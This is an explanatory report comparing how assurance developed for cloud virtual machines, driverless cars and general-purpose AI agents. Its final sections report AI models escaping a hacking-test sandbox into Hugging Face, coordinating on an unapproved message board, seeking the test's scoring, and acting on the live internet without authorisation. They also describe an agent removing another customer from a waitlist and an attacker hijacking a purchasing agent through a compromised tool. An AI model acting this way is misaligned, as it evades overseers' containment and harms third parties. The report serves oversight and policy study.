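The researchers could measure how heavily another customer on the same physical machine was using the cache and detect short bursts of activity, which might reveal the timing of someone's keystrokes. They did not read another customer's files or steal an encryption key, and they called their results on leaks preliminary. They advised providers to tell customers about the risk and give them some control over where their virtual machines ran.

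Amazon began offering that control in 2011. Customers could rent "dedicated" machines on hardware that no other customer used, but at first they paid an extra $10 an hour for each region, or $87,600 a year, on top of the rental charge. Private networks on EC2 also made the original mapping method ineffective, but by 2015 researchers had found other cheap ways to place their virtual machines on the same hardware as a target's in Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

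Xen had many security flaws. In September 2014, Amazon restarted about a tenth of its EC2 machines to fix one that might have let a customer read a small amount of another's memory. By early 2017, Xen's developers had issued about 200 security advisories. Even so, there was no widely known case of a criminal escaping from one EC2 customer's virtual machine into another's.

### SOC 2, FedRAMP and the CIA

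Few customers could inspect a data centre or judge a hypervisor for themselves. In a 2008 report, Gartner advised them to have a third party assess the risks. Auditors soon did this on a large scale, because a provider can show a single audit report to thousands of customers.

Amazon received its first such report in 2009, under an older accounting standard. In 2011 the professional body for American accountants introduced SOC 2, which became a common requirement in business contracts. The provider describes its security controls, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. The auditor checks samples of evidence, for instance by looking up when each of 25 former employees lost access. A Type 1 report covers a single date, while a Type 2 report covers several months.

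SOC 2 auditors examine whether a company follows its own procedures. They do not normally try to break out of a virtual machine, and they do not prove that nobody can. A customer can therefore learn a lot from the report about the risk of careless staff, but very little about the risk of a fault in Xen.

The US government created its own scheme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), in December 2011. Before then, each agency reviewed cloud services separately. Under FedRAMP, a provider must meet a standard list of controls, roughly 300 for systems of moderate sensitivity. An independent assessor tests the controls, and once one agency has accepted the results, others can reuse them. AWS received its first authorisation in May 2013.

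FedRAMP works like premarket approval, but only for cloud services sold to federal agencies. Some federal bodies started using the cloud before the program existed. Recovery.gov, the site that tracked federal stimulus spending, moved to EC2 in 2010, though it held information meant for the public.

The Central Intelligence Agency needed much more protection. In 2013 it gave AWS a contract worth up to $600 million over ten years, and in 2014 AWS opened a separate cloud for the intelligence agencies, cut off from the public internet. The CIA bought Amazon's software and experience without having to share machines with Amazon's other customers, so the contract did not prove that the public cloud was secure enough for intelligence work, as many people thought it did.

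### Meltdown and Spectre

On 3 January 2018, researchers revealed Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of flaws in the processors themselves. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work can still leave traces in the cache.

With Meltdown, a program tried to read memory it was not allowed to access. Many Intel processors fetched the data and started using it before they finished checking permission. The processor then cancelled the request, but the program could still work out the data by timing the cache. With Spectre, an attacker trained the processor to guess wrongly while it was running somebody else's program, so that the victim's code left traces of secret data.

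These flaws had been in processors since before EC2 opened. A more carefully written hypervisor would not have removed them, because they were in the hardware beneath it. *Citadel* (2023), a paper on safer isolation, says attacks of this kind get around almost all hardware and software isolation mechanisms.

The large providers had learned of the flaws months before the announcement and prepared fixes, some of which slowed customers' programs. AWS said that day that it had already protected nearly all its machines. Nobody has publicly documented a criminal using either flaw to steal from a cloud customer.

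AWS's revenue grew by about 47% in 2018, to $25.7 billion, despite this news. If customers' use of the cloud had depended on strong evidence of isolation, we would expect the news to have hurt sales. The quick repairs must have reassured people, and a company that left the cloud would have found the same flaws in its own processors. Leaving would still have removed much of the risk, since a company did not have to run strangers' programs on its own computers, but few seem to have thought it worthwhile.

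AWS had already begun replacing Xen. Its Nitro System, launched in 2017, moved storage and networking onto separate cards and left a much smaller hypervisor on the main processor. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) says that AWS staff have no way to log in to a Nitro machine or read a customer's memory, and that AWS has written these limits into its service terms. To address side channels, AWS also keeps different customers' machines from using the same processor core's inner caches at the same time, according to its paper *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*.

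The security company NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. It concentrated on the tools that AWS administrators use, so its review provides more evidence about protection from Amazon's staff than about protection from other customers.

### Capital One and customer mistakes

The best-known theft of data from AWS exploited a customer's badly configured firewall, not a flaw in the hypervisor. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, found the firewall, which Capital One was running on EC2, and made it return temporary credentials. These gave access to far more data than a firewall needed. She used them to copy information about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, mostly from credit card applications.

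Amazon's isolation worked as intended throughout. The requests carried valid Capital One credentials, so Amazon's systems treated them as authorized. Regulators fined the bank $80 million in 2020 for failing to manage the risks of moving to the cloud.

Providers say that security in the cloud is a shared responsibility: they protect the machines, and customers protect what they put on them. This fairly describes the Capital One case, but it is also convenient for the provider. Security experts had warned that EC2 made this kind of credential theft too easy. In November 2019 Amazon introduced a safer way for programs to request credentials, which would have made Thompson's method much harder. Poor permissions are now a concern with AI agents too, since companies give them access to internal systems.

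Isolation between customers does fail, often in software that runs above the hypervisor. In August 2021 the security company Wiz showed that a fault in a charting add-on let it get the keys to other customers' databases in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft disabled the add-on within two days and found no sign that anyone else had used the fault. A perfect hypervisor would not have stopped Wiz, because the customers shared the database service as well as the machines underneath.

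### What AWS has proved

In 2026 AWS began selling virtual machines with the kind of evidence that the VAX developers had wanted. It moved the part of the Nitro hypervisor that enforces isolation into a separate component called the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it must now request access to a customer's memory from the engine, which checks every request.

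Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* traces the idea behind the engine to the computer scientist John Rushby, who in 1981 proposed a "separation kernel" that would only enforce isolation. Small programs are easier to prove correct, and the older Nitro hypervisor would have been much harder because it also contained device drivers and business rules.

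AWS's engineers wrote the engine in a simplified form of the programming language Rust. For each operation, they wrote a contract specifying what must be true beforehand and what will be true afterwards. They then proved that the code for each operation always finishes and meets its contract, using a program called Isabelle to check every step of the proof.

The method catches mistakes that testers can easily miss. Suppose that a program adds 1 to a variable that can hold only numbers from 0 to 255. The addition is safe only if

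x ≤ 254

so the engineers have to prove that x can never be 255 at that point. The Therac-25's faulty counter would have failed such a check.

Correct operations could still leak information, so AWS also proved a property called noninterference. Write s ≈ t when an observer cannot tell two states of the computer apart. The property requires that

if s ≈ t, then step(s) ≈ step(t)

for every step the engine can take. Imagine two computers that each show a public 0, while one holds a private 0 and the other a private 1. If a program copies the private number into the public space, the computers show 0 and 1, and the observer has learned the secret. AWS proved that the engine's operations do not do this, apart from a few disclosures that it deliberately allows.

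Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists what these proofs establish:

- Nobody without authorisation can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Each verified operation does what its specification says.
- The code does not stop with an error while it is running.
- The code does not read or write outside the memory it is supposed to use.

They cover the main operations for starting, running and closing down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues say the work does not yet cover managing some attached devices or the virtual interrupt controller, which signals a virtual machine when a device needs attention. The proof has grown from about 260,000 lines in December 2025, when Mulligan (2025) announced it to other researchers in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, to about 330,000 by the following June.

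The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. That is a big assumption after Meltdown, a hardware fault. The proofs make a break-out through a software mistake much less likely, but AWS still needs other measures, such as keeping customers on separate cores, to prevent leaks through the processor.

Isabelle can check that the proof is valid, but a person has to judge whether the specification describes what customers need. Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. Until they do, most of the assurance comes from the company selling the product.

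The engine first went on general sale on 10 June 2026, in machines that use Amazon's Graviton5 processor (AWS's *Amazon EC2 M9g and M9gd general purpose instances are now available*, 2026). AWS added machines for heavy computing on 30 June, as SiliconANGLE's *New instances bring AWS’ Graviton5 CPUs to high-performance cloud workloads* (2026) reports, and machines with more memory at the end of August. Machines with older Graviton chips do not have the engine.

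University researchers verified hypervisors before AWS did. Columbia Engineering's *SeKVM* describes one such hypervisor as the first system to guarantee the security of virtual machines in the cloud through mathematical proof. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS's is the first verified hypervisor in ordinary use in a major public cloud.

Unlike Digital, AWS could spread the cost of the proof over a huge number of customers and did not make them choose between security and speed. According to AWS, its memory-heavy Graviton5 machines all have the engine built in and are up to 25% faster than the previous generation. The protection comes with a product that people want for other reasons, as SSL did with Netscape's browser.

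This makes it hard to tell whether the proof attracts any buyers. The customers InfoQ mentions, including Honeycomb and Airbnb, praised the machines for their speed. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, emphasised at the company's annual conference in December 2026 that the next Nitro card had four times the bandwidth. But he also said Nitro was one reason security-conscious companies chose AWS.

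### Which customers waited?

The cloud is still spreading, so the date of mass adoption is uncertain. In the European Union, 19% of firms with at least ten employees bought cloud services in 2014 and 45% did in 2023. These figures include services such as email as well as rented virtual machines. If most firms eventually buy cloud services, adoption probably reached half its final level in the early 2020s.

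| | Rented virtual machines |
|---|---|
| First sale | August 2006 |
| First working protection | Xen hypervisor, from first sale |
| First independent check | Co-residence study and first audit report, 2009 |
| First binding requirement | FedRAMP, December 2011, for US federal agencies only |
| First widely known serious incident | None from a hypervisor failure; Capital One, 2019, from a customer's mistake |
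| Mass adoption | Probably the early 2020s |

Cloud providers isolated customers from one another from the start, and independent audits of that isolation came well before mass adoption. Formal proof came after adoption, about twenty years after cloud services were first sold.

Some customers held back until they had better evidence. Start-ups and individual programmers mostly did not, because they had little to lose and could not afford their own data centres. Large companies often moved their less important work first and asked for audit reports and contract terms before moving the rest. Federal agencies needed FedRAMP authorisation for most new services after 2011, and the intelligence agencies wanted their own cloud.

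Health care shows how the standard for isolation could fall as people gained experience with the cloud. Some medical record services were already using the cloud when Ristenpart and colleagues wrote in 2009. American privacy law requires a hospital to have a contract with any company that stores its patients' records. When AWS began signing these contracts, it required customers to process the records on machines they shared with no one else. It dropped that condition in May 2017, nine years before it had a proof of isolation to offer. AWS evidently considered it enough that hospitals had contracts and audits and that a decade had passed without a famous break-out.

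## Driverless cars

Unlike a hospital choosing a cloud provider, a pedestrian has no choice about the software that controls an approaching car. American law still lets companies sell, without prior approval, software that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. In California, a company needs permits from two state agencies before it can charge for rides in cars with no driver. Both kinds of software rely on AI and operate on the same roads, so they allow a rough comparison of AI released with and without prior approval.

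### Self-certification and permits

Since 1966, American car makers have certified their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, tests some cars after they go on sale and can order recalls. Unlike the FAA, which approves aircraft designs in advance, NHTSA does not approve new models before they are sold. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and none measures how well software drives.

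Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human has to watch the road and be ready to take over. A Level 4 system does all the driving without supervision, but only under set conditions, such as a particular city or type of weather.

Tesla released Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in October 2015 by sending new software to cars that customers already owned. In May 2016 a Florida man died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing the road. NHTSA later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. In December 2023, eight years after the first release, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers.

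California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. A company that carries passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which has separate rules for free pilot rides and paid rides (CPUC, 2026).

### The death in Tempe

In December 2016 Uber began testing automated cars in San Francisco without a permit. The California DMV cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which did not require a permit. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe.

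The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the Uber car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road away from marked crossings. They had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent false alarms, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking during automated driving.

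The safety driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and Arizona's weak oversight.

A California testing permit would probably not have prevented the crash. Uber had obtained one in 2017, and the permit required trained drivers and insurance but no software review. Uber stopped testing for nine months after the crash and sold the project in 2020.

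### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had passed through every stage of California's system. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC let both Cruise and Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. In a legal challenge to Waymo's permit, published by the city's transport agency, SFMTA, the city complained that the CPUC had received reports of almost 600 incidents of driverless cars obstructing streets and investigated none of them.

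On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA. The DMV said Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars.

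Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

Cruise and Waymo held the same kinds of permit, so the permits did little to distinguish a careful operator from a careless one. Officials also lacked basic data. Companies had to report every crash during testing, but California's commercial permits did not require crash reports, according to an SFMTA summary. NHTSA did require them, but no federal body required companies to report their mileage, so outsiders could not calculate Cruise's crash rate.

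### Waymo's staged expansion

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. It tested cars without a safety driver in Phoenix from 2017 and received California's first permit to do so in October 2018, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

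Growth has been much faster since. In November 2025 the DMV enlarged the area where Waymo could operate in California, but CBS News reported that the company still needed the CPUC's approval to carry passengers in San Diego. Waymo opened its service in San Diego, Denver and Tampa in September 2026, after tens of thousands of people had signed up for access (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By November 2026 it was operating in 15 cities with about 4,500 cars.

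Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Texas did not require a permit at the time. The California DMV's list for 23 October 2026 shows that Tesla's robotaxi company had a permit to test with a safety driver.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a company claims its car will stop for a school bus with flashing lights. The argument might be that the cameras can detect the lights in any weather, that the software recognises them, and that the car brakes in time. The company supports each step with test results, and a reviewer can look for gaps, such as a lack of tests with a bus partly hidden behind a lorry.

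Waymo sets acceptance criteria for each new version of its software and checks the results before release. Its overall aim is an "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo itself decides how much risk is reasonable, although it says it also has its safety case analysed independently.

California made safety cases part of its permit process in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that a company must also complete 50,000 miles of testing in cars with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one.

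That distance is too short to show much by itself. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets it uses have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 per 50,000 miles. If these crashes happen at random, an average driver has an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A driver who has them twice as often still has a 69% chance. Most of the assurance before deployment therefore has to come from the safety case.

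Assurance for a driverless car cannot be a formal proof like the one AWS produced for its isolation engine. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) explains that a driving system's behaviour depends on its training data and on what its sensors detect on the road. Further training changes the system, so evidence about the old version may no longer apply.

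### Waymo's crash record

Crash records test a safety case after deployment. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction | 95% confidence range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
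| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates. The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human figures. Waymo takes the human figures from police reports, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

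The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' crash-rating body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Companies had to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

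Waymo estimated that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who did not adjust for unreported crashes, used 1.49. But they also counted fewer of Waymo's crashes, so both studies found a reduction of just over 80% in injury crashes. The result does not seem to depend on one way of counting crashes.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a driverless car can do better than that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

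### How many miles it takes to count deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. American traffic kills roughly one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about 2.7 deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even a perfect record over that distance would not quite show that Waymo was safer. If its true rate were the same as the human one, the chance of no deaths in *m* miles would be

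e^(−m ÷ 100,000,000)

This falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. One death would raise the distance needed for the same confidence to about 470 million miles, and two deaths to about 630 million. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit an empty Waymo and other vehicles waiting at a traffic light.

Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. Suppose driverless cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. Over a billion miles we would expect eight deaths instead of ten, but the human total could easily vary by three either way through chance. Over 10 billion miles we would expect 80 deaths instead of 100, and the difference would be about twice the typical chance variation. Waymo drove about 220 million miles in the 18 months to June 2026. At that pace it would need more than 60 years to reach 10 billion, although its fleet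 is growing.

Waymo agrees that its cars have not driven far enough to compare deaths alone. The serious injury figures are useful evidence because many causes of serious injuries also cause deaths. They are weaker evidence about high-speed crashes because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

### Freeways and school buses

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from all the state's freeways, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways in other states.

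The company also recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or injury, so the injury statistics would not have included them. A second recall covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

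Software recalls can be quick, but the new version may not solve the problem. Waymo issued one in 2025 because its cars passed stopped school buses. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency is examining whether the recall worked, according to Chen (2026) in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

Since June 2025, federal rules have exempted companies from reporting many minor bumps. This makes their crash reports easier to compare with police data. California's new rules also require companies to report mileage, but there is still no national requirement to do so.

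### What slowed driverless cars?

Level 2 driver-assistance software reached millions of cars without prior approval, while Waymo had about 4,500 cars after 17 years. But permits explain little of this difference. About 55% of Waymo's driverless miles through June 2026 were in California, which had the strictest permit system. Waymo also opened in San Diego at the same time as in Tampa, although Florida does not require a state permit for driverless cars.

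California banned heavy driverless lorries until April 2026, and FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* says that many companies based there had to test in states such as Texas. Texas had allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, but the first regular driverless freight service there did not start until 2025, because the companies needed those years to make the technology work.

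Liability probably mattered too. The driver of a Level 2 car is usually responsible for supervising it, so a manufacturer can release imperfect software and rely on the driver to catch its mistakes. Without a driver, much more of the responsibility falls on the company. That gives it a reason to wait, mainly because the technology might fail. Fines were a minor concern. Cruise's two federal penalties totaled $2 million, a tiny fraction of what General Motors had spent on Cruise.

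Technical immaturity therefore seems to have slowed deployment the most. Waymo needed 11 years to offer the public driverless rides in Arizona, where regulators required very little. Permits did cause some local delays, and Waymo might have expanded faster if it had not expected regulators to react to a crash.

| | Level 2 software (Tesla Autopilot) | Driverless taxis in the US |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | October 2015 | 2020 |
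| First working protection | Human supervision, from first sale | Safety drivers, during testing |
| First independent check | Federal investigation, 2016 | California permit review, by 2018 |
| First binding requirement | Federal crash reporting, 2021 | California's testing rules, 2014 |
| First widely known serious incident | Florida death, 2016 | Tempe death, 2018 |
| Mass adoption | Unclear | Not yet |

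The clearest advantage of California's permits was that the DMV could act quickly after something went wrong. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, and barred Waymo from freeways six days after its cars entered the construction zone. Autopilot's main recall came more than seven years after the Florida death. NHTSA first had to investigate and build a case that Autopilot was defective, whereas the DMV could restrict a permit until the company showed it had fixed the problem.

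## General-purpose AI models and agents since 2022

OpenAI needed no permit to release ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, whereas Waymo needed several before it could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The model behind ChatGPT was harder to test than a driving system because people could use it for almost anything they could describe in words, from drafting a letter to asking about a rash. Since 2024, companies have also used such models to build and sell agents that can change files, send emails or place orders.

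A developer can test an AI model before releasing it, and a company can assess the model before using it for a particular job. Developers can also limit what a model does on their own computers, where staff often use new models for research and testing well before customers do. A check at one of these three points may miss problems at another. For example, a law that covers only the models a developer sells does not apply to an unreleased model that the developer's own staff are using.

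### Adoption and the checks in place

ChatGPT had some safeguards from the start because OpenAI had trained it to refuse many harmful requests. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI also invited outside experts to look for dangers. But OpenAI chose the experts and decided what to do about their findings, and legal duties came later.

| Date | OpenAI's weekly users | Checks in place |
|---|---:|---|
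| November 2022 | ChatGPT opens | OpenAI's own training and tests |
| November 2023 | 100 million | Tests by outsiders whom OpenAI invited |
| October 2025 | Over 800 million | EU duties for general-purpose models, without fines |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | California's disclosure law; EU duties backed by fines |

The user figures are OpenAI's own, and the last one covers all its products. Even so, about two thirds of its current users had joined before January 2026, when the first American state law on frontier models (the most capable ones) took effect.

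At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. More people in Italy also began using tools to get around national blocks. Evidently, many users wanted ChatGPT even though the regulator's concerns were unresolved.

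About 6 billion people are online. If nearly all of them eventually use a chatbot, mass adoption, meaning half of eventual users, will come at about 3 billion users, which is still some way off. If only 2 billion ever do, the halfway point is 1 billion, and OpenAI alone has already passed it.

Companies have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The best American figures come from the Census Bureau, which surveys employers every two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% of businesses had recently used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording. On the new question, use rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every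 two weeks*, a summary of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the same survey that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using it by October 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI around the end of 2025. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) explain in their summary of the paper that only about one in ten businesses answered the survey in that period, though this still yielded some 117,000 responses. They also found that 57% of the firms with AI used it in only one to three functions, most often sales and marketing.

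Other surveys give much higher numbers. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of firms actively used AI. Firm size cannot explain all of the difference, since even the largest American firms in the Census data are far below 69%. The wording of the question probably matters too. The Census Bureau asks about the last two weeks, so a firm where a few managers occasionally consult a chatbot might answer the two surveys differently. The executives in the 2026 survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

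None of these figures counts agents separately, so they cannot show how many companies let AI act without supervision.

### Why some companies hold back

According to Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, the lack of assurance is the biggest barrier to AI in older industries. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, bases this claim on interviews. In one, Dave Garland, who runs the investment arm of the American estate agents' association, describes companies as "completely paralyzed" by uncertainty. But Fathom also writes that every major sector now uses AI in decisions with serious consequences.

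The most common reason companies give for not using AI is that they don't need it. Among North Carolina businesses that did not plan to use AI in the next six months, about 63% said it was not applicable to their work and roughly 22% mentioned privacy or security, according to the state's Department of Commerce. Businesses could choose more than one answer. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* likewise found that businesses most often cited a lack of need and a lack of skills. Fewer mentioned ethical concerns, but those that did considered them the most serious obstacle.

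Lack of assurance probably keeps a minority of companies from using AI. These companies may matter disproportionately, since a bank or hospital has more to lose than a small shop. Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, told Fathom that it would be unworkable to have outsiders audit every use of AI, but that outside audits made sense for high-risk decisions. Even so, American health care businesses have adopted AI slightly faster than businesses in general. Kent Applied reports that their use rose from 18.1% to 27.6% over the same eleven months.

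### Agents and the people meant to watch them

Many companies started using agents before they had decided who was responsible for them. In a survey Cisco published in October 2026, 38% of 2,050 IT and engineering staff said their organisation had no clear ownership of AI monitoring. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, also reports that 85% thought it important to see when an AI system was making things up, but only 58% said their organisation could monitor this effectively. Cisco sells monitoring software under the Splunk brand, so it benefits if customers think they have a problem.

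AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, writes that some of these organisations reviewed AI projects with procedures designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it. A slow review can therefore leave a company knowing less about its own use of AI, as happened with cloud services in the 2000s when employees bought them without permission.

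An AWS-commissioned survey of European businesses found that more than half used AI, but only 24% had a documented approach to using it responsibly. If the 24% is a share of all businesses, nearly half of those using AI could have had such an approach. AWS sells AI services, so it has less reason than a monitoring company to exaggerate the danger.

Government agencies have also found agents in use where they advise against using them. On 1 May 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and five partners, including the US National Security Agency, published joint guidance on adopting agents carefully (CISA, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), describes it as the first guidance from the "Five Eyes" intelligence allies specifically on agents. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals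 Directorate, 2026), states that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, but advises organisations to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

In one of its examples, a company gives a purchasing agent access to email, contracts and payment systems, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The company's records look normal because the agent had permission to do all of this. As with the theft from Capital One, strong isolation between customers would not help.

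In non-binding advice, the agencies recommend starting with small tasks, keeping permissions narrow and making sure people can reverse what an agent does. Until tests and standards improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a case in which a consumer's agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. The customer who lost the place had not chosen to use an agent.

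### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, disclosed that an intruder had spent about four days in its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its own AI models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. CSIS reports that OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safety limits for the test, and that they got out through a previously unknown software flaw. The intrusion did not affect customer data.

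Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Their METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes agents coordinating the attack through a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. CSIS says the models were looking for the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they seemed to be looking mainly for information on how OpenAI was scoring it.

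A check on sales would not have stopped this intrusion, because OpenAI was not selling anything. The test was a form of assurance, the kind that governments and insurers want labs to do more of. Testers may have to let a model try dangerous things to learn how dangerous it is, and they must then contain a system whose abilities they do not yet know.

There were other escapes that summer. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside company during a similar test.

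METR wants independent researchers to investigate what causes such incidents, including whether a particular part of a model's training encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court may eventually decide who was liable, but other labs will have had to decide how to run their own tests long before then.

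### Models that labs held back

Labs have sometimes waited before releasing a model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because its hacking ability had improved sharply. It gave the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. CSIS writes that the model had already found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

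Most customers got a model of the same class two months later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay gave software makers time to repair flaws and Anthropic time to add safeguards. Neither release needed a regulator's approval, although CSIS notes that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5.

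Holding a model back also makes assurance harder, because fewer outsiders can examine it. The insurance broker Gallagher Re complained in June that restricted releases left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

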